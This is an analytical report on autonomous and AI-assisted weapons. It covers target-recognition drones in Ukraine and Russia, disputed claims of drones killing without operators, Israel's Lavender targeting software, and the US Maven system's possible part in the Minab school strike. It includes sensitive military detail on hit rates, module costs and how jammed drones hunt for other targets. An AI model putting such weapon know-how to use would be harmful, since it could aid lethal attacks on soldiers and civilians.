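Ukraine's long-range drones rely heavily on navigation software. They must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints. But people choose the targets carefully. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that each mission came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages. The operator also steered most of the final approach by hand.

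With terminal guidance, by contrast, a pilot controls the drone until the last stretch. For example, with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, the pilot flies the drone towards the front. If jamming begins on the way, the pilot can have the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target on the video and locks on. The software flies the drone from there, although the pilot can still make small corrections if the link is working. Bondar calls this last phase "a fully autonomous strike", but under the Pentagon's definitions the weapon is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target.

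A drone's pilot may lose the chance to call off the attack. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 loitering munition locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A person had presumably chosen the vehicle, so the mistake does not make the Lancet an autonomous weapon. But nobody can stop a drone that drifts towards a civilian car after its link has failed.

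Drones with target recognition are harder to classify, because the pilot may or may not have to approve the targets the software finds. ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, can recognise infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. Its maker wants drones that can fly to a specified zone, find targets and attack them without communication. A drone used this way would be an autonomous weapon, even if it ran the same recognition software as one whose pilot approves every target.

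Correctly recognizing a target also does not make it lawful to attack. A camera image may be enough to identify a minivan but not to determine whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

### Hit rates and the cost of a miss

According to Bondar's dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, ordinary drone strikes succeed around 10 to 20 percent of the time, while strikes by drones with autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, succeed around 70 to 80 percent of the time. Frontline operators put the rate for most cheap FPV missions slightly lower, at 10 to 15 percent, and said even highly skilled pilots usually reached only 30 to 50 percent.

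If every drone has the same chance of hitting, whether or not earlier drones missed, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate.

| Type of strike | Hit rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strikes without autonomous navigation | 10 to 20% | 5 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilots without it | 30 to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| Strikes with autonomous navigation | 70 to 80% | 1.25 to 1.4 |

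This fits the statement in Bondar's study that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Another statement there, that autonomous navigation makes a strike "three to four times more likely to succeed", fits only the bottom of the range. An increase from 20 to 70 percent is 3.5 times, but an increase from 10 to 80 percent is eight times.

The improvement is much smaller for highly skilled pilots, between 1.4 and 2.7 times. The software therefore helps inexperienced pilots most, which matters to an army that has to train many pilots quickly.

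The difference grows if a commander wants to be nearly certain of a hit. Two drones with a 75 percent hit rate have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. With a 15 percent hit rate, the commander would need about 17 drones for the same chance.

The module is also cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes one with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. If a $100 module raises the hit rate from 20 to 70 percent, it lowers the cost per hit for any drone worth more than $40. If the pilot already hits half the time, the module still pays for itself on drones that cost more than $250. These figures exclude installation, but they show why an army might buy such modules without wanting to remove people from decisions about targets.

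The hit rates are best treated as rough because they come from interviews, not flight logs, and some of the people interviewed sell the technology. Several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers, so they are unlikely to be invented, but people in a small industry may be repeating the same estimate. It is unclear whether the 70 to 80 percent includes drones that crashed or lost contact before the pilot could lock on to a target. A hit means that the drone came down within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where it can destroy it.

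Few drones had the technology in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones its industry built.

Bondar concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". By her standard, an autonomous system must achieve its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. A crude drone that attacks the first vehicle it detects would not meet that standard, but it would still be an autonomous weapon. Her conclusion therefore does not rule out isolated uses of autonomous weapons, and she wrote only that Ukrainian systems "typically" did not find, select and attack targets independently.

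An attack without infantry can still be controlled entirely by people. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all the machines by remote control.

### From trials to routine use

The Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research organisation, was more sceptical in June 2025, finding that neither side had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with image recognition for almost two years described the technology as still "raw". The manufacturer said it worked reasonably well on fixed-wing drones, but that quadcopters had trouble getting within range and following moving targets, and could not recognise a target from 500 metres.

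Bondar, by contrast, reported an average recognition range of about a kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. The two accounts may refer to different equipment, since many FPV drones used cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution. In that case, the one-kilometre figure would apply to the better systems, and a typical frontline drone would have had a shorter recognition range.

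In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Joanna Kakissis reports that by October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone from The Fourth Law with terminal guidance software that takes over for the last 500 metres. Kakissis watched a test outside Kyiv in which an employee drove a car along a dirt road and a pilot selected it on the video. After a red flash confirmed the lock, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

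The company's staff told NPR that humans select the targets. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the same kind of image recognition can be used to navigate, to fly towards a target or "to choose a target autonomously". The company had set out a five-step plan in Bondar's study, starting with terminal guidance and moving on to drones that drop bombs and return, find targets automatically, navigate without satellites, and take off and land by themselves. The drone Kakissis saw was still at the first step in terms of choosing targets.

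### Swarms that wait for permission

In a swarm, drones share information and divide up tasks with little or no human direction. Bondar found only small experiments of this kind in Ukraine. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* summarises a later Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian forces had since used software from the company Swarmer in more than a hundred missions. Most involved three to eight drones, and the company had tested up to 25 together.

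In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two more drones follow with explosives. The software determines which of them attacks and when. If one drone fails, another takes over its task. The mission needs three people (a planner, a navigator and a pilot) instead of nine.

An operator marks the area and authorises the attack once a target has been identified. The swarm is an autonomous weapon if the operator can approve a whole area and let the drones find whatever is in it, but not if the operator authorises an attack on one particular bunker and the drones only arrange the timing among themselves. The Decoder's account mostly supports the view that operators authorise specific targets, though it also says that the drones work out the method of attack after a person has marked the area. Analysts considered these missions the first consistent use of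 swarm technology in combat. Military experts reserved the term "full-scale swarm" for hundreds of drones acting together.

### The ten-drone test near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a claim that drones had killed soldiers without any human control over the choice of target. Its headline, "Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time", presented this as fact, and the Oxford Internet Institute used the same title for a 2026 page. According to Tom's Hardware, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who had spoken at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

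Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions in what he called "Terminator mode". The test took place near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, though some accounts name Bakhmut instead. The drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

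If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under both the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, because the software chose whom and what to attack after people had chosen the area and the moment of launch. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the software did little to distinguish fighters from civilians or from soldiers trying to surrender, so the commander would have had to know that neither group was in the area.

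According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence that soldiers have died in attacks that drones completed without an operator. Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to. The embassy's role as host does not confirm it either.

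Kokhanovskyy is in a position to know about such a test, but he also has a commercial reason to make Ukrainian drones sound formidable. Shortly after the claim appeared, Small Wars Journal reported that he was building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. The casualties are also uncertain, because nobody watched the attack as it happened, and people relying on an inspection flight over a heavily contested part of the front could easily mistake the results of shelling for those of a drone strike.

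Kokhanovskyy's claim is more direct than the UN panel's about Libya in 2020, because he described a specific test, gave the number of drones and said that people had died. But he has ties to the industry, while the panel was independent of the manufacturer.

Later writers have dropped the uncertainty. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article published days before the review conference in Geneva, presents the test as an established event with "at least two" dead. Its call for new rules does not depend on whether the test killed anyone, since the technology Kokhanovskyy described is plausible either way. But the article adds no evidence of what happened beyond the original interview.

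### Ukraine's position on human involvement

Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It takes part in the Geneva talks and has supported UN resolutions that stress the role of humans in the use of force. UNITED24 Media reports that the Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception.

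Small Wars Journal describes Ukraine's rule differently, as a ban on using AI during the final stage of interception. Taken literally, this would outlaw terminal guidance, which the Ukrainian military buys and dozens of its units use. The version that requires human verification is therefore more likely to be right.

It is also unclear how firm the rule is. According to the same UNITED24 Media article, Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, and Bondar found no definition of them in Ukrainian law or policy. Without a definition, a commander might consider choosing an area to be sufficient human involvement, while a diplomat in Geneva might expect a person to approve each target.

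Ukrainian officials have sometimes promoted capabilities that seem to conflict with the rule. In February 2024, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital transformation minister, said Ukraine would soon have an equivalent of Russia's Lancet-3 with image recognition. In May 2025 he announced a "mothership" drone that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and, according to the announcement, autonomously find, identify and strike targets, including aircraft, air defences and critical infrastructure. The Institute for the Study of War said it was unclear how autonomous the mothership was. If planners choose an airfield before launch and the drones only locate the aircraft parked there, the dispute over what counts as selecting a "specific target group" arises again.

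President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned the UN General Assembly that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Ukraine's position is consistent if its leaders want as much autonomy as possible up to the decision to attack. Officials described roughly this aim to Bondar, saying they hoped to automate everything from intelligence gathering onwards and limit human input to decisions about attacks.

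Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to AI. His objection applies much less to the pilot in NPR's demonstration, who found the car before handing control to the software and so had no machine recommendation to defer to.

### Russian drones up to the strikes on Kyiv

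Russia began using image recognition on the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. In May 2025, the Tyuvik's developers said they had begun serial production of the light attack drone, which homes in on a target after an operator has chosen it. Both drones use terminal guidance, and by that description neither is an autonomous weapon, because an operator still chooses the target.

Another Russian drone may have completed attacks without an operator the same month. A Ukrainian expert in electronic warfare reported a group of six drones whose wings had different colours so that they could recognise one another. The drones reportedly detected, classified and selected targets, and did not need an operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in test groups of two to six. If the description is correct, this was a far larger use of autonomous weapons than the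 test Kokhanovskyy described. But the Institute for the Study of War was passing on reports, and recovered hardware could not have shown whether operators let the drones choose their targets. Even 50 a day was a small number in this war, since Ukraine alone was building about 5,500 drones a day in 2024.

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a petrol station but hit a wall and exploded, Yildirim (2026) writes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, citing New York Times reporting. Several experts described it as an experimental AI system. Yildirim writes that these could be the first reported civilian deaths in the war from a completely AI-driven system.

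Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI, in the drone's wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they could read its object-recognition code because it was unencrypted. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

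The code is much better evidence than the computer, because the German company Quantum Systems puts the same type of computer in the unarmed reconnaissance drones it supplies to Ukraine, which find targets for others. Readable code can show which objects a drone was looking for, and the propane tanks are consistent with a search for something specific. But Russian planners could have chosen that petrol station before launch and used the software only to find the tanks on arrival. In that case, it was terminal guidance that ended in a crash. If they sent the drone to the city to look for any fuel tank, it was an autonomous weapon. That would also be more alarming, because such an attack could strike any petrol station in range.

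*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, makes a similar distinction. It reports that Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact. It cites Ukrainian intelligence for drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose their own targets. It adds that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by camera in the 1980s, comparing images of the ground with stored ones. The price has since fallen. Some of the Russian systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent, a hobbyist's computer that costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

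On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. One jet-powered drone hit a car park beside the National Opera, burned more than ten cars and damaged the German embassy across the street. The next day, another hit a shopping centre in the residential Obolon district and killed at least four people. A further drone that day killed one person in an apartment block.

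The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. He believes Russia was using the city as a test range, to adjust its camera-based guidance and to learn from residents' videos where the drones had landed. This would explain why Russia attacked by day, when the drones are less effective. Russia may also have chosen daytime to frighten people and stop ordinary life.

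Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelenskyy on military technology, said that if Ukrainian jammers disrupt such a drone, its standard program keeps it looking for a target as long as it has fuel. Under a different program, he said, it strikes anywhere. The Financial Times reported his account, and the Ukrainian article *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* repeats it.

A drone that behaves in the first way can become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight, over a city of millions. Russian planners may have chosen a power station as its target, but once jamming throws the drone off course, its software searches for something else to attack. The Pentagon's policy instead calls for weapons to stop or ask for further input. Beskrestnov was describing how the drones are programmed in general, and it is not known whether software chose the opera's car park, the shopping centre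 or the apartment block.

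## Machine-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

The Israeli military in Gaza and the US military in Iran have used software to produce targets far faster than analysts could by hand. Israeli and US officials say that a person approves every strike, which puts the practice outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. Israeli intelligence officers have said that early in the Gaza war this approval often took about 20 seconds and consisted of checking that the target was a man. The Israeli military denies this. In Iran, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 war. The evidence so far points more to outdated intelligence that nobody rechecked than to a software fault.

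### Software that stops short of the weapon

A decision-support system can handle most of the steps before an attack is approved. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, places these systems at an earlier stage of military decision-making than weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024), which has long campaigned for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, examined four Israeli tools and concluded that none was an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately whether to attack.

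Almost any weapon, including a bomb with no computer in it, can be used to kill someone the software picked out. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, explain that the software's results pass through coordination and timing systems into the attack schedules of jets, artillery, drones or ground troops.

Accounts of Gaza often confuse this software with drones that have autonomous functions, partly because Israel used both in the fighting of May 2021. New Scientist reported that year that Israeli forces had sent a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants. As with the Ukrainian swarms, whether this one was an autonomous weapon depends on what its operators approved. In a 2023 lecture, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said that the unit had used new software in May 2021 to identify the commanders of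 Hamas missile squads. This software had no camera or warhead. One example of the confusion is the introduction to Woodcock and Rehak's interview, which says that the Lavender system detects people and vehicles in real time. That sounds like a drone's camera software, but Woodcock herself describes a system that processes data.

### How Lavender rated people

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in April 2024 in an investigation published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the software.

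By their account, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Human Rights Watch believes it uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning, in which analysts first label people they already believe to be militants. The algorithm looks for features these people have in common, then searches for the same features among everyone else. Nobody labels confirmed civilians, so the algorithm doesn't learn which of those features civilians share.

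Outsiders do not know which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine" and mentions features such as being in a chat group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses. In a war, many people change phones and addresses for reasons unrelated to fighting.

An officer has to set a threshold before the score identifies anyone as a target. At its peak, the officers said, Lavender flagged 37,000 people, about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. A senior officer among them, whom Abraham calls B., said the number kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. On days when targets ran short, B. said, officers attacked at a lower threshold, and the software then began to flag police and civil defence workers.

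The military used two other tools alongside it. The Gospel proposes buildings, rather than people, as targets. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished, the military used it to refill its list of targets quickly and keep up the pace of the bombing. Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an operator when they reach a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function.

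### The 90 percent figure

The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They judged 90 percent to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were flagged by mistake.

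The sample of 300 cases was large enough that chance would usually shift a result of 90 percent by no more than three or four percentage points. But the check applied to a particular threshold. Lowering that threshold would normally add people who resemble known militants less closely, so the error rate should rise. The result also depended on whom the checkers counted as a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

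A correct name could also lead to the wrong person. B. said that targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. A sample that checked only whether a named man belonged to Hamas would not have caught these mistakes.

Nobody has published a count of how many people flagged by Lavender were killed, though B. said that the army "took out thousands of people" through the automated process. The officers disagreed about the timing. One said that the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that it approved automatic use of the lists after about two weeks. The officers said that by the time of the investigation, the army had stopped producing junior targets in large numbers, partly because of American pressure.

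### Denials and later testimony

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told The Guardian, which had received the material before publication, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. The military said it used no AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denied having "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

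The denial about prediction is hard to believe as stated. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The speaker did not call it Lavender, but Human Rights Watch thinks it was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation took place before the war, and this evidence does not depend on anonymous witnesses.

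The rest of the dispute is harder to settle, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules or if commanders counted a very brief check as an independent examination. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts of the unnamed sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the evidence suggests that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems.

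The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israeli target officers were apparently content with a probability of 80 percent. If this was the chance that a target was a militant, one in five people targeted at that level would be misidentified. Abraham later directed the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, with Rachel Szor. It premiered in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers.

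Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but they do not independently confirm the first investigation. Abraham conducted both investigations, and the directors write that they had already published some of the film's testimony in earlier articles. The IDF replied that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities, or even whether they had served. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports a longer rebuttal issued three weeks later, in which the military denied that it had let AI select targets or approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths. The witnesses fear retaliation, which is a good reason to stay anonymous, but while they remain anonymous, outsiders have to trust the journalists who met them.

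### What a reviewer can do in 20 seconds

B. told Abraham about spending 20 seconds on each target and doing "dozens of them every day". At that pace, a reviewer working without a pause would check 180 targets an hour. The table shows how that rate falls as each check takes longer. The last column assumes 50 reviewers each working eight hours a day.

| Time per target | Targets per reviewer per hour | Reviewer-hours for 37,000 targets | Days for 50 reviewers |
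|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 206 | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 3,083 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 37,000 | 93 |

A reviewer can listen to a recording and tell whether the voice is a man's in 20 seconds. B. said this was the only check, because Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female target meant the machine had made a mistake. A reviewer might also have time to read a name and an age. It would take far longer to find out whether the phone had changed hands, whether another man had the same name, or whether the target was a fighter or a civil defence worker. With an error rate of 10 percent, 18 of the 180 people approved in an hour would be misidentified, and checking for a male voice would remove only the women among them.

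The figures also suggest that the army had time for longer checks. A reviewer who passes 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each spends 20 minutes a day on checks, although other tasks, such as estimating how many civilians a strike would kill, may have filled the rest of the shift. At five minutes per target, 50 reviewers could have checked the entire list in about eight days. One of Abraham's sources defended the short checks, saying that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

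### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's main decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. It combines intelligence from many sources in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that this condenses hours or days of work into minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that during the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, senior US officials said Maven identified high-priority targets and helped choose the weapons for them.

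Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average does not measure how long each review took. If 50 teams had shared the work evenly, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners had probably also prepared many targets before the war began. The rate in Gaza was lower, about 430 a day over the first 35 days, yet officers there described checks much shorter than the rate in Iran would have required.

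A strike on the first day destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, near a naval base that US forces were attacking at about the same time. Klare reports more than 170 dead, mostly students, and The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a US military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible.

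Most accounts attribute the strike to outdated intelligence. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that a note about them went unread and the military's databases did not exchange information. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require whether or not AI is involved.

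Others suspect that AI made the mistake more likely. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. According to Newsweek, officials have named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings. By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings.

The role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that worked with Maven, is also disputed. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets and instead helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the school. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive,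 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The public evidence is consistent with this, but the company has an interest in avoiding blame and the investigation remains secret. Palantir's statement could also be true if the software worked exactly as designed but showed planners an out-of-date record.

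A slower review would have saved the school only if the reviewers had looked beyond the file. Semafor points out that people with only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. But the school had a website and was active on social media, and recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Someone with half an hour and instructions to look for signs of civilian use would probably have found this evidence.

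### Whether fast approval is human control

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds each, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. B. took a similar view of the job, reporting "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sariel's book supports this reading from the opposite perspective, treating people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Bode adds that people tend to trust machines too readily and to prefer acting over not acting.

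A Ukrainian pilot who has found a tank on video may need less than twenty seconds to check the target, but a reviewer of Lavender's list had a name, a score and perhaps a voice recording, and no independent way to judge whether the score was right. The number of targets reviewers rejected would help show whether they did more than remove women from the list, but neither the military nor the journalists have published it.

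The opposing argument is that the orders people gave matter more than the software. According to the officers, commanders decided to treat junior militants as targets, to bomb them at home with their families, and to use unguided bombs to save money. Two officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, although the limit changed over time. The military denies that it set such limits in advance.

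Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes, each of which kills the target and 15 bystanders, and ten of the targets are civilians whom Lavender flagged by mistake. The strikes kill 1,510 civilians. Without those ten mistaken strikes, 160 of them would have lived, but the other 1,350 would still have died in strikes on correctly identified militants. Real strikes did not all reach the limit on bystander deaths, but the example shows why better software or more careful identity checks could not have prevented most of the civilian deaths under these rules.

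However, the army could hardly have applied those rules on the same scale without automation. In earlier wars, officers built a case against each human target by hand, which was possible because there were only a few dozen. It stopped being possible once commanders extended the list to junior militants. The software made it practical to bomb thousands of homes while recording each attack as a separate decision. But Ben Daniel recounts that two days into the war, the chief of staff said the army lacked 5,000 approved targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu replied that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. A government with that attitude might have caused enormous destruction without target software.

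The two arguments are therefore compatible. In Gaza, if the officers' account is accurate, people had real control over the threshold, the permitted number of civilian deaths and the choice to strike homes, but very little over the judgment that a particular man belonged on the list. In Minab, the public evidence shows that the people who approved the target were working from a file they should have checked, but it does not show that they approved it in a hurry.

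### Beyond the reach of a ban on autonomous weapons

A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover machine-generated targets that a person approves. A government could ratify it and continue to approve 180 names an hour, because a person would still authorise each attack. The treaty might even give armed forces a reason to keep a reviewer purely for compliance. If other militaries come to accept such cursory approval as normal, human involvement will be a weaker safeguard in every other rule that relies on it.

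Existing law applies. Human Rights Watch argues that militaries would violate the laws of war, and could commit war crimes, if they harmed civilians by acting on the software's recommendations without enough scrutiny. But a prosecutor would need to know what the reviewer saw and how long the review took, and militaries keep those records secret. A new rule could require them to preserve such records, or to have evidence independent of the software before each strike. The expert group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems, so a binding rule like this under the Convention would need a new mandate, which either Israel or the United States could block.

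## Military spending and the interests it creates

The Pentagon asked Congress for about $74 billion in fiscal year 2027 for drones, other uncrewed systems and defences against drones. Most of that depends on a special spending bill that may never pass, and the request does not show how much would pay for weapons that choose their own targets. Spending on this scale could still make a government less willing to accept a ban, because it creates stockpiles, jobs and war plans that a ban would threaten.

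The diplomatic record only partly supports this idea. Britain argued against a ban on autonomous weapons while saying it was not developing any, and Germany has supplied AI-guided drones to Ukraine while proposing international rules.

### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field, within two years, thousands of uncrewed systems cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon also hoped to make an enemy spend more on shooting down each drone than the drone cost.

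The systems the Pentagon chose included the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, and several other small aircraft. Seven companies were to supply software for autonomy and for controlling the machines. According to a former defence official, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025.

In late 2025 the Pentagon made Replicator part of a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). An opinion article in Defense One (2026) says that Replicator's progress had stalled, its funding had been inconsistent, and it had no permanent place in the department.

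The new office received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls this apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

Only $1 billion of the Pentagon's $54.6 billion drone request is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The other $53.6 billion would have to come from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Novelly reported in *‘A terrible risk’* (June 2026) that senators in charge of spending had made another such bill for defence less likely.

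*Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft spending bill, includes an additional $3 billion for DAWG. Even if that comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the office would get only about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted.

| Item | Fiscal year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 2023 | $300 million | Request to move money from other programmes |
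| Replicator | 2024 | $200 million | Appropriated |
| Replicator | 2025 | $500 million | Requested |
| All autonomous and remotely operated systems | 2026 | $13.4 billion | Requested |
| DAWG | 2026 | $225.9 million | Received |
| DAWG | 2027 | $54.6 billion | Requested, with $53.6 billion dependent on reconciliation |
| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | 2027 | $20.6 billion | Requested |
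| Drones and counter-drone systems, including $3 billion more for DAWG | 2027 | $6.2 billion | Senate committee draft, not law |

### Uncrewed systems and autonomy in the same totals

The Pentagon's 2026 budget request was the first to list autonomy as a separate category, at $13.4 billion. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* breaks down the total. About $9.4 billion, or 70 percent, was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft. Surface vessels accounted for $1.7 billion, underwater systems for $734 million and ground vehicles for $210 million.

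Autonomy funding is hard to trace in the Pentagon's budget request. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found it by searching budget documents for terms that included "remotely operated" as well as "autonomous". A remotely operated aircraft has a pilot, so much of this money may have nothing to do with machines that select targets.

The 2027 figures combine even more kinds of spending. The Department of War (the Trump administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense) divides the $53.6 billion among five areas in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026): software that lets machines work together ("collaborative autonomy"), logistics, preparing forces, defence against enemy drones, and purchases meant to assure manufacturers of future orders. The separate $20.6 billion includes one-way attack drones and the MQ-25,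 an uncrewed refuelling aircraft.

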